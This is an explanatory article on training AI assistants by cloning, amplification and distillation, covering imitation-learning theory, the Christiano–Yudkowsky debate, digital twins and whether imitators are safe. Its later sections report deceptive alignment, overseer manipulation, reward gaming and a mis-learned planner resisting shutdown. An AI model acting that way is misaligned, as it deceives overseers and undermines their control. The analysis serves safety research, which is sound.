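# Training AI assistants their overseers can understand and trust: cloning, amplification and distillation

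## Why an assistant can be too different to understand or too capable to trust

Cloning and iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) are two methods for training an AI assistant under a person's supervision. Cloning, or imitation learning, trains the assistant to do what its overseer would do in the same situation. In IDA, a person works with many copies of the current assistant, the next assistant learns to reproduce the group's output, and the cycle repeats. The overseer, who may be a person alone or a person with help from AI, supplies the training signal by demonstrating the task or judging the assistant's work. Both methods belong to research on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what the people they work for want. Alignment researcher Paul Christiano set out much of the theory in essays during the 2010s.

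A common example is the job of a personal assistant, which includes following instructions, writing emails, finding a time for a client's recurring team meeting, ordering lunch and balancing a budget. A chess program can learn from wins and losses because the rules determine who won, but no rule determines whether an assistant served a client well this month. A curt email may have saved an hour or ended a friendship, and the client may never learn which. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, observed that in much office work, goals shift while people work towards them, and colleagues may disagree afterwards about the quality of the result. If someone could write down exactly what a good personal assistant maximises, a strong enough learning system could become far better at the job than any human. Because nobody can, the overseer has to convey the goal in some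 other way.

### What an overseer can teach with

Training produces a policy, which gives the probability π(a | s) that the assistant takes action a in situation s. For an assistant built on a language model, the situation is the text so far, including the client's request, the calendar and earlier messages. The actions are pieces of text, some of which trigger software to send an email or book a room.

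One way to shape the policy is by demonstration. The overseer answers the client's emails herself for some weeks, and the developer stores each situation with her reply. Training then adjusts the policy to make those replies as probable as possible, by maximising the sum of log π(a | s) over the stored pairs. A self-driving car can learn from a human driver this way, with camera and lidar readings as the situations and the driver's steering and braking as the actions. The developer doesn't need to know what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. Christiano (2016) pointed out in *How common is imitation?* that much ordinary machine learning is imitation under other names: object recognition systems copy human labellers, translation systems copy translators, and voice transcription systems copy transcribers.

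The overseer can also rate single actions. For example, the assistant drafts a reply, and she scores how sensible it looks before anyone knows its consequences. Her score serves as a reward, a number the policy is trained to increase. Learning from rewards by trial and error is called reinforcement learning. Christiano made this idea precise in *Approval directed agents*, one of his essays on the alignment website Arbital. His agent estimates how highly the overseer would rate each possible action if she considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

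The overseer can instead wait and reward results. At the end of the month, the client rates his satisfaction with a single number, which becomes the reward. Training then favours whatever series of actions raises the expected total of future rewards, even one that no person would have thought of. The overseer does not have to understand any of those actions.

### From narrow training to broad training

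These signals range from narrow to broad, depending on how far the assistant may depart from what a person would do or recognise as reasonable. Imitation is the narrowest, frequent ratings of single actions are almost as narrow, and rewards for eventual results are at the broad end.

A system that infers what people want from their behaviour can be easy or hard to understand and trust, depending on which wants it infers. Christiano's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, on Arbital, contrasts two such systems. A narrow learner works out that its user is trying to schedule an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, and helps with that. An ambitious learner works out the user's preferences about the distant future, well enough to keep pursuing them if the user died tomorrow. It might spend months on projects the user would never have started, because it calculates that they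 better serve the user's deeper aims.

Broad training carries more risk because the reward is almost always a stand-in for what the overseer wants, as the satisfaction score is for the client's interests. An assistant that learns from the score alone may learn that it rises when meetings go smoothly, and also when the client never hears about the meeting that went wrong. A stronger learner searches more thoroughly for such gaps, so fully optimizing an objective that is almost right can still be disastrous. Cloning doesn't search for ways to raise a score, and a clone's actions stay roughly within the range of known human behaviour, which people have long experience of handling. This lowers the risk but doesn't remove it, since people conceal mistakes too and a copy may be imperfect.

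The same restriction limits what the assistant can do. A perfect copy of a mediocre personal assistant is just as mediocre, though faster and cheaper. Ratings raise the limit a little, because people can often recognise good work they could not have produced. Even so, an approval-directed agent acts only when the action looks good to both agent and overseer, and Christiano accepted in his Arbital essay on approval that the lesser of their two abilities limits the quality of its decisions. An approval-directed chess player, for example, makes the moves its overseer thinks are good, even if other moves are better.

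Details of the training can shift a method along the range. Suppose the overseer rates every action, but the assistant learns to maximise the sum of its ratings over a whole year. It could then gain by creating situations in which its actions look especially good, like a firefighter who starts fires to put them out. Adding up the ratings over a shorter period weakens this incentive. A recent method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), shortens the period to a single action. As the Google DeepMind researcher David Lindner described it in an interview with Filan (2025), training optimises each action against a human's judgement of whether it is good, and gives the assistant no credit for setting up high rewards several steps later.

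It is not obvious how much the cap on narrow methods matters. Christiano thought narrow learning would go further than most safety researchers expected. People have clear intermediate goals, such as staying in effective control of the AI systems they deploy, and an assistant could pursue those with all its ingenuity. People with good assistants can also form and carry out much more sophisticated plans than people without them, so help with short-term goals may achieve a great deal in total. He conceded that a sufficiently clever machine will make better long-term plans than any human, and that people will want to use that ability. IDA is an attempt to reach that ability using only narrow training at each step.

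### Opacity and the capability gap

An overseer who wants more than a copy of herself faces two dangers, and they can occur separately.

An assistant may think so differently from its overseer that she cannot judge its actions. For example, an AI system might propose a design for a particle accelerator and support it with an argument that no physicist can follow. The physicists could approve the design and see what happens, or they could refuse it. But if they refuse everything they cannot follow, they permanently give up much of what the system could do for them. They face this dilemma even if the system's motives are excellent.

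An assistant can also be opaque when it is weaker than its overseer. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes a weak agent that solves a Sudoku puzzle and hands over only part of its solution. A stronger overseer wants to reward partial answers that belong to some complete solution. She can find complete solutions of her own, but most of them do not match the squares she was given, so she cannot tell whether those squares belong to one. The weaker agent knows because it filled in the whole grid first, and the overseer's greater general ability does not give her that knowledge.

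The other danger is that an assistant becomes so much more capable than its overseer that the overseer's judgement no longer restrains it. Ratings restrain an assistant only while good work is the easiest way to earn a good rating, and past some level of skill, producing work that merely looks good may be easier. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, gives the example of an AI system whose confident answers survive human scrutiny even though the system knows they are wrong. Shah, Irpan and colleagues see no fundamental barrier to AI exceeding human level, and they expect supervision to become harder as the gap widens, especially when a system works at machine scale and speed. They therefore do not plan to rely on human overseers alone for sufficiently powerful systems.

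An assistant that writes in a familiar style can still deceive an overseer who is less capable than it is. It may state a false conclusion in her vocabulary and support it with the kind of argument she would use herself. Because she can follow every sentence, she may check less carefully. Making an assistant easier to read therefore reduces opacity but may do little to prevent deception.

The two dangers interact because an overseer needs to tell an honest error from a deliberate one. Alignment concerns what an assistant is trying to do, and an aligned assistant can still get things wrong. For example, it might buy a client apples because it believes he likes them, when he prefers oranges. More knowledge would fix that error, but it would only make an assistant with bad aims more effective. Shah and colleagues draw a similar line between misalignment, in which a system knowingly causes harm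 that its developer did not intend, and mistakes, such as an agent overloading a power line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. The two can look identical from outside, so an overseer who cannot see what the assistant knew has little evidence for telling them apart.

Christiano argued in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* that manipulation may well become a threat before cloning becomes practical. The systems that developers build will probably excel at some things and fall below human level at others, so they "may be able to manipulate the user while being unable to imitate them". A system must match a person at everything the job involves to imitate her, but it may need only one weak point in her judgement to manipulate her. Training on approval suits weak reasoners, which are unlikely to fool the rater, and training by imitation suits reasoners powerful enough to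 reproduce human behaviour well. A system with uneven abilities may suit neither method, because it could fool the rater but not imitate people well.

### The overseer's position in 2026

Current AI systems are uneven in much this way. Lee used estimates from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to trace the length of the software tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a human programmer would need. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, managed tasks of about 30 seconds. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, managed tasks of about 12 hours. The uncertainty range for that estimate was wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest problems in the test. By November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) had reported as a main finding that the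 abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and getting harder to measure.

AI progress has been fastest where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two METR tests of judgement in which models did worse. The models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful, and scored philosophical arguments less well than humans did. Reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, but it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Most of a personal assistant's work is of this kind, and for that work the overseer's own judgement has to provide most of the training signal.

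Meanwhile, the volume of work to oversee has grown quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour workdays of work, much of it on code, for every workday of human labour in the company's research organisation. People still intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's research and development, up from almost nothing at the start of the year, and that the company has more than 30,000 agents at work at any one time.

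OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that machine intelligence is not directly comparable to human intelligence. He added that a system doesn't have to match every human ability to be very useful or very dangerous, and that as it surpasses people in more ways, they find it harder to judge how capable it is. OpenAI has relied heavily on reading its models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before they answer. Pachocki reported that this is becoming less dependable, partly because models have become better at manipulating their own reasoning and partly because they can now do more without writing it down.

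### What each method should contribute

Cloning should limit the assistant to actions the overseer would take herself, so that they are familiar to her and no cleverer than her own. Approval-based training should let the assistant take actions she can recognise as good but could not have come up with, without rewarding it for later outcomes. Amplification should strengthen the overseer by letting her call the current assistant many times, so that together they can do work that neither could do alone. Distillation should turn this group, which is slow and expensive to run, into one fast model that behaves enough like the group to keep whatever made it trustworthy.

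People disagree about whether the combination can work. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) argues that approval still has promise, but that none of the distillation and amplification algorithms is likely to work very well. It raises two difficulties for an AI that checks its plans against an overseer's approval. First, the AI would have too many plans for a human to judge. A single person going about the day considers several plans a second, and a useful AI workforce would consider billions or trillions, so a learned substitute would have to replace the human judge and might diverge from her. Second, the overseer may not understand a plan well enough to judge it. If the AI wonders whether to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", an invented name for an idea beyond present knowledge, a faithful imitation of the overseer cannot rate the plan, because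 the overseer has no idea what the words mean. Christiano's answer is to scale up the overseer and the assistant together, so that each new assistant has a judge with better help than the previous judge had.

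## Copying the overseer, and what happens when the copy is imperfect

### How a clone learns and why its errors compound

The standard way to clone an overseer is behavioural cloning, which was used in the earlier example of the recorded emails. A developer records what the overseer does in each situation, fits a policy to the records by maximum likelihood (making the overseer's actions as probable as possible), and then lets the policy do the job alone.

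The fitting step minimises a loss, a number that measures how badly the policy predicts her:

L(π) = −Σ log π(a | s)

The sum runs over all recorded pairs. Her actual reply to an email adds 0.69 to the loss if the policy gave it a probability of 50%, and 4.6 if the policy gave it 1%. If the policy gave it a probability of zero, the loss is infinite. Large language models are first trained to minimise this loss. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) treats text prediction as a special case of behavioural cloning, in which the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word.

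The records cover only situations the overseer reached. Suppose the clone of a personal assistant books a client into two meetings at once. The clone then receives complaints and requests to reschedule. The overseer never double-booked anyone, so her records contain no examples of how to answer such messages. The clone's next action is therefore more likely to be wrong, and may lead to a situation even less like those in the records.

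Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) give the classic bound on this damage in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Suppose the task has T steps, each with a loss of at most 1, and the clone errs with probability ε per step in the situations the expert visits. The first error can come at any step and, in the worst case, spoils every step that follows, so the expected extra loss is at most T²ε. For 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the bound is 10, whereas isolated errors would add only 0.1 in total. Some problems do show this quadratic growth, so ruling it out requires further assumptions.

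Their remedy, called DAgger (for dataset aggregation), also trains the clone on the expert's responses to situations the clone itself reaches. After a first round of ordinary cloning, the clone attempts the task, and the expert states what she would have done in each situation it reached. The developer adds her answers to the earlier data and trains a new clone. In the example, the overseer would write the apology for a double booking she never made. After enough rounds, the best clone's extra cost is at most about uTε plus a constant, where ε is now the error rate in situations that the clones visited, and u is the most extra cost that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When she can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. An action that nobody can undo, such as sending a confidential file to a competitor,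 can make u as large as T, and then DAgger has no advantage over ordinary cloning in the worst case. In tests on a kart-racing game and Super Mario Bros., DAgger outperformed earlier methods.

DAgger also takes up a lot of the expert's time. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes a variant called ThriftyDAgger, in which the robot asks the expert for help only in situations that look new or risky. It detects new situations by training several policies and checking where they disagree. It detects risky ones by estimating the chance of finishing the task. If either estimate is poor, the robot asks for help at the wrong moments.

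### Newer theory on compounding errors

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that much of the apparent weakness of plain cloning came from the way earlier work had measured its errors. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, they proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the clone's expected total reward falls short of the expert's by no more than

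8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here n is the number of demonstrated runs, |Π| is the number of policies the developer is choosing among, and R is the most reward that one run can earn. The length of the task, T, does not appear in the formula. If every step can earn up to 1, then R equals T and the shortfall grows in proportion to T rather than T².

The proof uses the probability that the clone and the expert disagree at least once during a run, rather than counting errors step by step. Until their first disagreement they pass through the same situations, so this probability is the same whichever is in control. A clone that rarely disagrees with the expert at any point in her runs will therefore rarely disagree with her in its own runs. Minimising the log loss keeps these disagreements rare. Foster and colleagues trained clones to control a simulated walking robot and to play an Atari game, and the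 gap between the clones' performance and the expert's did not grow with the length of the task.

The result has conditions that a human overseer may not meet. People vary their replies to similar emails, and when an expert's behaviour varies, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the task length. The candidate policies must also include one that behaves exactly like the expert. Rohatgi and colleagues showed that when none does, next-token prediction can produce a model whose errors grow with the length of the text, even when a much better candidate was available. They proved that no training objective that adds up losses token by token can fully avoid this growth. Other methods can avoid it in principle, but they also showed that no efficient algorithm can come close to doing so in the simple class of models they analysed.

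Asking the expert helps most in this case. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, designed an algorithm whose learner only has to be able to represent the expert's value function, not everything she does. This function gives the total reward to expect after each action if the expert takes over from there. They proved that recorded demonstrations alone cannot provide this benefit in general. Their method outperformed both plain cloning and DAgger by its widest margins when they made the learner's neural network much smaller than the expert's.

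The problem is harder for robots because their actions, such as steering angles, vary continuously. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that a clone with a smooth, deterministic policy can make errors that grow exponentially with task length, even in systems where small disturbances die out by themselves. Committing to several actions at a time reduced the errors in their simulations, and they proved that sufficiently varied demonstrations also help. The result does not apply to an assistant that works by writing, because text consists of separate tokens.

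### Christiano's copycat

Christiano considered cloning as a safety method in Arbital's *Against mimicry*. His "copycat" predicts what its user would do in its situation and does that. The appeal is that it never does anything the user wouldn't do. It will not hatch a scheme to take over the world, for example, unless the user would do so in its place, and anyone can understand why. In his essay on how common imitation is, Christiano added that the trouble with scaling up such systems is not that they become dangerous. They may simply stop working, so that developers replace them with something else. (Whether a good copy would really be harmless is a separate question.)

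He answered several objections before reaching the one he thought serious. One was that it may be unclear what it means for a person to be in an AI system's situation. He proposed letting the user operate the system by remote control, so that her outputs have the same format as the system's. She will still know things that the system's sensors miss, but the system can predict her actions as well as its own inputs allow.

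Another objection is that people are bad at many tasks that machines do well, such as controlling a robot's joints. In response, Christiano proposed imitating a person who already has help from AI. One system could learn basic movements, and the person could combine them to do something complicated. A second system would learn to copy the person and the first system working together. IDA repeats this step many times.

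A system that solves a problem by predicting how a person would solve it can use any technique that improves its predictions, so the approach is less roundabout than it may seem. For example, if the user is going to follow a sensible plan, a planning algorithm can help predict which one.

### The robot that learns to fail

Christiano's serious objection concerns a copycat that cannot do what the person does. He imagined a human teaching a robot to stack blocks. The human succeeds in about 3 seconds in 95% of trials, and in the other 5% the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over almost exactly as the human does. The trainer would like it to stack them slowly, but under many natural definitions of good imitation, a robot that fails every time counts as the better imitator.

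One such definition uses KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

The sum runs over the possible outcomes x, which here are a fast stack, a slow stack and a collapse. The divergence depends on which distribution comes first, so there are two cases to work out.

Putting the robot first gives KL(robot ‖ human). The human never stacks slowly, so if the robot does so with any probability q above zero, the sum contains q log(q/0), which is infinite. The divergence is finite only if the robot fails every time, in which case it is log(1/0.05), or about 3.00 using natural logarithms. Even if the human stacks slowly once in a thousand trials, the best imitator still fails 98% of the time.

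Putting the human first gives KL(human ‖ robot), which is infinite for every policy because the robot can never produce a fast stack. To compare policies, suppose noise gives the robot at least a 0.001 chance of each outcome. The human's fast stacks then contribute 0.95 × log(0.95/0.001), or 6.51, whatever the robot does. The robot can change only the remaining term, 0.05 × log(0.05/f), where f is its probability of failing. This term shrinks as f rises, so the robot should again fail as often as possible.

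| Robot's policy | KL(robot ‖ human) | KL(human ‖ robot), with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Always fail | 3.00 | 6.36 |
| Stack slowly 95% of the time, fail 5% | infinite | 6.51 |
| Always stack slowly | infinite | 6.71 |

Behavioural cloning minimises the quantity in the last column, because the expected log loss equals KL(human ‖ robot) plus a term that doesn't depend on the robot. Other measures of imitation also favour failing over stacking slowly. A robot that always fails matches the human in 5% of trials, while one that always stacks slowly never does. A judge trying to tell the robot from the human could identify the robot immediately from a slow stack, but not from a collapse.

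By this calculation, a slow stack is no more similar to a fast stack than a collapse is. A trainer could fix this example by measuring how many blocks end up in place and ignoring the time. But she would then be telling the robot which features of her behaviour matter, and the attraction of cloning was that she didn't have to. Christiano saw no easy and principled way to avoid this problem. He concluded that a realistic copycat isn't guaranteed to do only what its user would do, and that the user shouldn't want that guarantee, since the best thing the robot can do is something she never does. He thought the most obvious response was to go back to maximising something, such as a rater's score for how well each action reproduces the intended behaviour. That reintroduces some of the risks of optimisation, so he still thought it worth trying to repair imitation. One such repair combines imitation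 with the overseer's approval.

### Why an exact copy may need more ability than the original

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI risk, argued in 2018 that imitating a person exactly generally takes more ability than outperforming them. The research institute MIRI published his critique together with Christiano's replies. Yudkowsky's example was Shusaku, a nineteenth-century Go master. Building a program that beats Shusaku is easier than building one whose play a scholar cannot tell from his. Similarly, a person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but cannot imitate one without pencil and paper. An imitator needs all the original's abilities in addition to its own. Yudkowsky therefore expected that a machine able to pass a strict version of the Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human in conversation, would probably be smarter than any human.

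This is a problem for anyone who wants to use cloning to keep an assistant's abilities close to the overseer's. A perfect clone would act no more cleverly than she does, but the system producing its behaviour would have to be able to model an entire human mind. If that system ever stopped imitating her, it could be too capable for her judgement to restrain. Yudkowsky pointed out that developers may be able to build dangerous AI well before they can build an exact imitator. He added that they cannot rely on exact imitation to make the first such imitator safe, because that system has to exist before exact imitation is possible.

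Yudkowsky nevertheless found exact imitation attractive because it would rule out hidden additions to the AI's output. Suppose a developer trains an AI system to write programs that solve a Rubik's Cube. She can easily test whether a program solves the cube, but not whether it also makes the computer's memory transmit phone signals. An exact copy of an honest programmer would not add such a hidden function.

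How much of this protection an imperfect copy keeps depends on how it differs from the original. Yudkowsky thought a copy that behaved exactly like Christiano with a slightly lower IQ would still be fairly safe. But if we know only that people cannot tell the copy from a human, it could have any flaw that people cannot detect.

Christiano fully agreed that exact imitation is the harder task, but he had not planned to rely on it. He wanted to train imperfect imitators that make plenty of mistakes without working towards harmful ends, so that they could be less competent without being less aligned. He would check for harmful ends by using a more capable overseer that could see some of the imitator's reasoning. Yudkowsky doubted that this leaves a useful middle ground. He feared that if developers relaxed the standard enough to make imitation easy, the thing imitated might no longer be intelligent,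 human or known to be aligned.

Chess offers a partial test. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) observes that programs that can outplay any human have existed for over 20 years. Predicting what humans will play has proved much harder. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that Maia-3, a model trained to predict human moves, matched 57.1% of them in tests. People do not always play the same move in the same position, so even a perfect model would score below 100%, and nobody knows exactly how far below.

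Some of the shortfall comes from information the model lacks. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) describes a model that also takes the players' clock times as input. It beat Maia-3 by 1.34 percentage points overall and by 4.92 points when players were very short of time. Scrambling the time data removed most of the larger gain. Christiano's remote-control answer allows for inputs that are unavailable to the clone, and this experiment gives an idea of how much worse a clone can do without them.

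Copying a particular player is harder still. Tang and colleagues raised their prediction accuracy from 51.4% to 53.2% using 20 of a player's games, where earlier methods had needed about 5,000. Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, adapted a general model to 16 champions, including Fischer and Kasparov. The average share of moves the model matched rose only from 45.0% to 45.5%.

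### How closely language models reproduce particular people

Language models can pass for a human much more easily than for a particular human. *Who are you?* (2026) cites an experiment in which judges thought GPT-4.5, prompted to adopt a persona, was the human in 73% of games. *Individual Turing Test* (2026) compared a target individual's real answers with simulated ones. Five strangers chose the best simulations about as often as the real answers, or more often. Seven people who knew the individual chose the real answers most often. Both groups were tiny, but the acquaintances' preference was statistically significant.

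Researchers have run larger tests with "digital twins", language models that receive a record of one person's past answers and then answer new questions as that person. People's own answers vary over time, so researchers usually compare a twin's accuracy with how well the person reproduces their own answers weeks later. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cites two encouraging results. Twins that Park and colleagues built from interviews and surveys were 86% as accurate as the people themselves on a general social survey. Twins from the Twin-2K-500 dataset, each built from more than 500 of a person's answers, reached about 88% on the same measure.

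Much of this accuracy requires no knowledge of the individual. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) notes that in Park's experiment, models given only demographic facts scored 74% on the same survey, and the twins scored only 66% on economic games. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 new studies with people from Twin-2K-500, covering 164 outcomes such as willingness to share a news article. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match, the twins scored 0.748, a model with no personal information scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. The correlation across people between the twins' answers and the real ones averaged only 0.20.

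In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) identified what the twins were missing by splitting each answer into the average human answer to that question and the person's deviation from it. In all four datasets, predicting the average for everyone was more accurate than using a language model. Human inconsistency does not explain this, because where people had answered the same questions twice, 61% of the variation in their deviations was stable. Most of the stable part consisted of quirks about particular questions, such as liking jazz more than most people do but disliking cilantro. The language model recovered about a tenth of these quirks, while the same people's earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%.

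Additional training on human answers, the method closest to cloning, made the model worse at predicting individuals. The share of variation that it explained through such quirks fell from 4.3 to 1.7 percentage points in one dataset and from 5.7 to 0.5 in another. In the first dataset, training also widened the spread of the model's answers from 63% of the human spread to 93%, so they looked more like the answers of a varied population. A developer who checked only the overall pattern of answers would have thought the copies had improved.

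Survey answers are only an indirect guide to how a clone would do someone's job. An assistant trained on its overseer's emails would have records much closer to its task than a personality questionnaire is to a question about news articles. That relevance may matter, since Ahn and colleagues found that the model recovered far more on questions about support for policies than on other questions. The newest models they tested were ones such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and later models may do better. Still, an overseer trusts her own judgement on particular questions, such as which client will take offence at a short reply. A clone that gave the typical person's answer would lose this judgement and still look accurate on average. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports the same problem with personality tests, where a low average error often meant only that the model had stayed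 close to the typical score.

### Predicting the user instead of assisting her

One proposal is to train language models mainly to predict their users. Developers now train most chatbots to play an assistant, a separate character with its own personality and perhaps its own goals. They could instead train an amplifier, which predicts what the user would have produced with more time, energy or money. Autocomplete already does this on a small scale. It finishes a sentence as the user would have finished it, and it would "turn rogue" only if the user were about to type something rogue.

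The prediction becomes harder to define as the imagined resources grow. If the amplifier predicts the story that a user would write in an afternoon, she can check the prediction by spending an afternoon writing one. It is much less clear what she would write if she spent a year on an email to her manager. If the imagined resources include hired help, the amplifier also has to predict the people she hires, who have their own aims and may deceive her. In the extreme case, the familiar assistant, the user only asks and an imaginary helper does all the work, so no real person's behaviour could show what the helper would do next.

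Amplifiers face practical obstacles too. A developer who starts from a model already trained as an assistant may get one that imitates the user but keeps an assistant's habits. Rewarding the amplifier for good results would also shift it from predicting the user to doing whatever earns the reward. And the work on digital twins suggests that models still miss much of what distinguishes one user from another, even when the users have no extra resources. IDA would approximate the imagined year of work with many short sessions, in which simulated copies of the user divide the job and pass the pieces to one another.

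## Whether a good copy of a person would be safe

Even if a developer overcomes these difficulties and trains a highly accurate imitator of a person, the imitator could be dangerous if it pursues aims the person doesn't have, or if it behaves like her only in familiar situations. This matters for IDA too, which starts with copies of a person and builds more capable systems out of them.

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argued that even a very advanced imitator would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept its extinction if they had such control. An imitator that took control and let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation, easily distinguished from a human. But training pushes an imitator to be indistinguishable from a human, and a more advanced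 imitator should come closer to that. Cohen and Hutter concluded that anyone who predicts a catastrophe must carefully defend each step of the predicted scenario. They do fear AI systems that plan over the long term, because developers train those to be as competent as possible rather than as human as possible.

The first premise is weaker than it looks. Nobody has ever had the means to take over the world, so the fact that nobody has done it is poor evidence of what people would do if they could. A copy with only human abilities would also lack the means, but then its limited abilities would keep people safe, whatever its motives. The second premise is stronger, since anyone who accepted human extinction would be accepting the deaths of their own family and friends. The argument also covers only extinction, and not lesser harms such as the fraud that a faithful copy of a fraudster would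 commit.

### Goals and beliefs inside a predictor

Cohen and Hutter answered six arguments for the opposite conclusion. In most of them, part of the imitator takes over the whole system to pursue its own goals.

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that a system that predicts people well has to decide what to pay attention to, and that those decisions serve the goal of accurate prediction. Most goals are easier to reach with complete control over humanity, so he concluded that the part of the system that directs attention would seek control. Cohen and Hutter replied that this part has only ever affected a calculation that ends when the prediction comes out. It could explain its experience with a simple model in which its choices affect only that calculation. A model in which its choices also change the outside world is more complicated and includes effects it has never observed. They also considered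 the objection that it must understand the Earth to predict people, and that the Earth includes the computer it runs on. They answered that choosing an action requires a model of what would happen if the computer did something else, and facts about what the computer actually does don't supply one.

In 2023 Yudkowsky argued that a system able to simulate a person's means-end reasoning must be able to do such reasoning itself. Cohen and Hutter answered that a system can contain a planner without carrying out its plans. If an imitator simulates someone planning to order computers by email, the plan stays in memory until something sends the emails. They added that the imitator has to simulate human reasoning, which is often a bit lazy. Their first point is less reassuring for a personal assistant, whose job includes sending the emails, but an assistant that imitated its overseer accurately would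 still be carrying out the plan the overseer would have made.

In a 2022 story by Gwern Branwen, a system trained on human text starts treating its own recent output as part of the origin story of a superintelligent AI, and continues the story. Cohen and Hutter thought this unlikely unless someone set it up deliberately. Even then, the imitator would write what a human author would write, and no human author knows a plan that would really work.

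Christiano's stranger argument, from 2016, is that a predictor might take seriously the hypothesis that intelligent beings in another universe are broadcasting its data. These beings would match human behaviour exactly until a well-timed "mistake" served their interests. To do so, they would have to pick our world out of all the worlds worth exploiting. Cohen and Hutter replied that the data could come from one of those worlds without the beings, which is a simpler explanation. Christiano thought his argument was only possibly correct for the AI systems that people will actually build.

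### Copying a planner imperfectly

The machine learning researcher David Krueger suggested in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) that a model trained to imitate people could be dangerous because it learned their way of planning slightly wrong. People make decisions by planning, so a flexible model that favours simple explanations should learn something close to a human planning process. It probably won't learn that process exactly, and a small error in a planner can have large effects. For example, the human may plan only a limited time ahead, or want only a limited amount of anything, and the model may learn a version without the limit. If a clone of an assistant who wants this week's meetings to go well planned instead for the meetings of the next thousand years, it would have reasons to gather resources and to prevent anyone from switching it off.

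Cohen and Hutter restated the argument in terms of simplicity. "Achieve X as well as possible" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would", so an imitator might adopt the simpler idea wherever both fit the records. They gave two replies. First, an imitator has to fit all its data, and an explanation in which people act like humans in most situations and like perfect optimisers in a few would be cumbersome. Second, no human has ever behaved optimally in the dangerous sense, which would mean taking over the world just to be sure of success. Even someone who agonises for hours over the wording of a paper is easy to tell from such an optimiser. If a slight change to the imitator's explanation would make it fit better, training will make that change.

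This is a good answer when the records reveal the difference, but they may not. Suppose one planner looks a year ahead and another looks ahead without limit. Both might answer a routine email the same way and differ only if they found the password to the company's servers, a case the overseer's records may not contain. Both would then have the same loss, and the learner would favour the simpler explanation, which could well be the one without a limit. In Cohen and Hutter's favour, a planner without a limit would probably find something to gain in many everyday situations too, so a large and varied set of records should expose it unless it was hiding its aims.

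Krueger was very uncertain how much the problem matters. He noted that errors in imitation may be fairly harmless, and that developers could restrict training to models that cannot plan. This restriction would presumably make the copies worse, since the people they imitate plan.

### A planner that hides during training

In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues described deceptive alignment, in which a planner hides its aims. Suppose training produces a network that contains a planner with a goal of its own. The planner works out that it is being trained, and that if it imitates badly, training will change its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. It therefore imitates well until the developer deploys the system, and then pursues its goal. Its loss during training is as low as an honest imitator's, so the developer cannot detect it from the loss.

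Cohen and Hutter pointed out that Hubinger and colleagues' examples involve reinforcement learning, not imitation, and show only that deception could happen. They then raised two objections to the version of the argument about imitators.

The plot requires the planner to believe that it will still exist after the next adjustment to its parameters, and that its later outputs will change the world. Training doesn't favour these beliefs, because it selects only for accurate predictions now, and a planner that believed nothing existed beyond the current calculation would predict just as well.

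The other is that the planner could not protect itself. Some part of the network must work out what the human would do, because the output is accurate. During training, the planner only approves that part's answer, and Cohen and Hutter remarked that a rock could do the same. Training should therefore replace the planner with a fixed "yes", or turn its parameters to something useful, such as spotting exceptions. The planner cannot prevent this through its choice of outputs, because it can only approve the answer or not, while each training step adjusts a vast number of parameters at once. If the planner shares parameters with the part that imitates, Cohen and Hutter expect its abilities to fade more gradually, much as a network trained on both pictures and music would forget the music if training continued on pictures alone.

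They admitted that the argument is not conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built. It is strongest against a planner that doesn't improve the predictions. Krueger's planner does improve them, because a system that predicts a person who plans will often do better if it also plans. Training would therefore favor keeping such a planner, and one with slightly wrong aims could survive because it improves the imitation.

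### An imitator that asks for help

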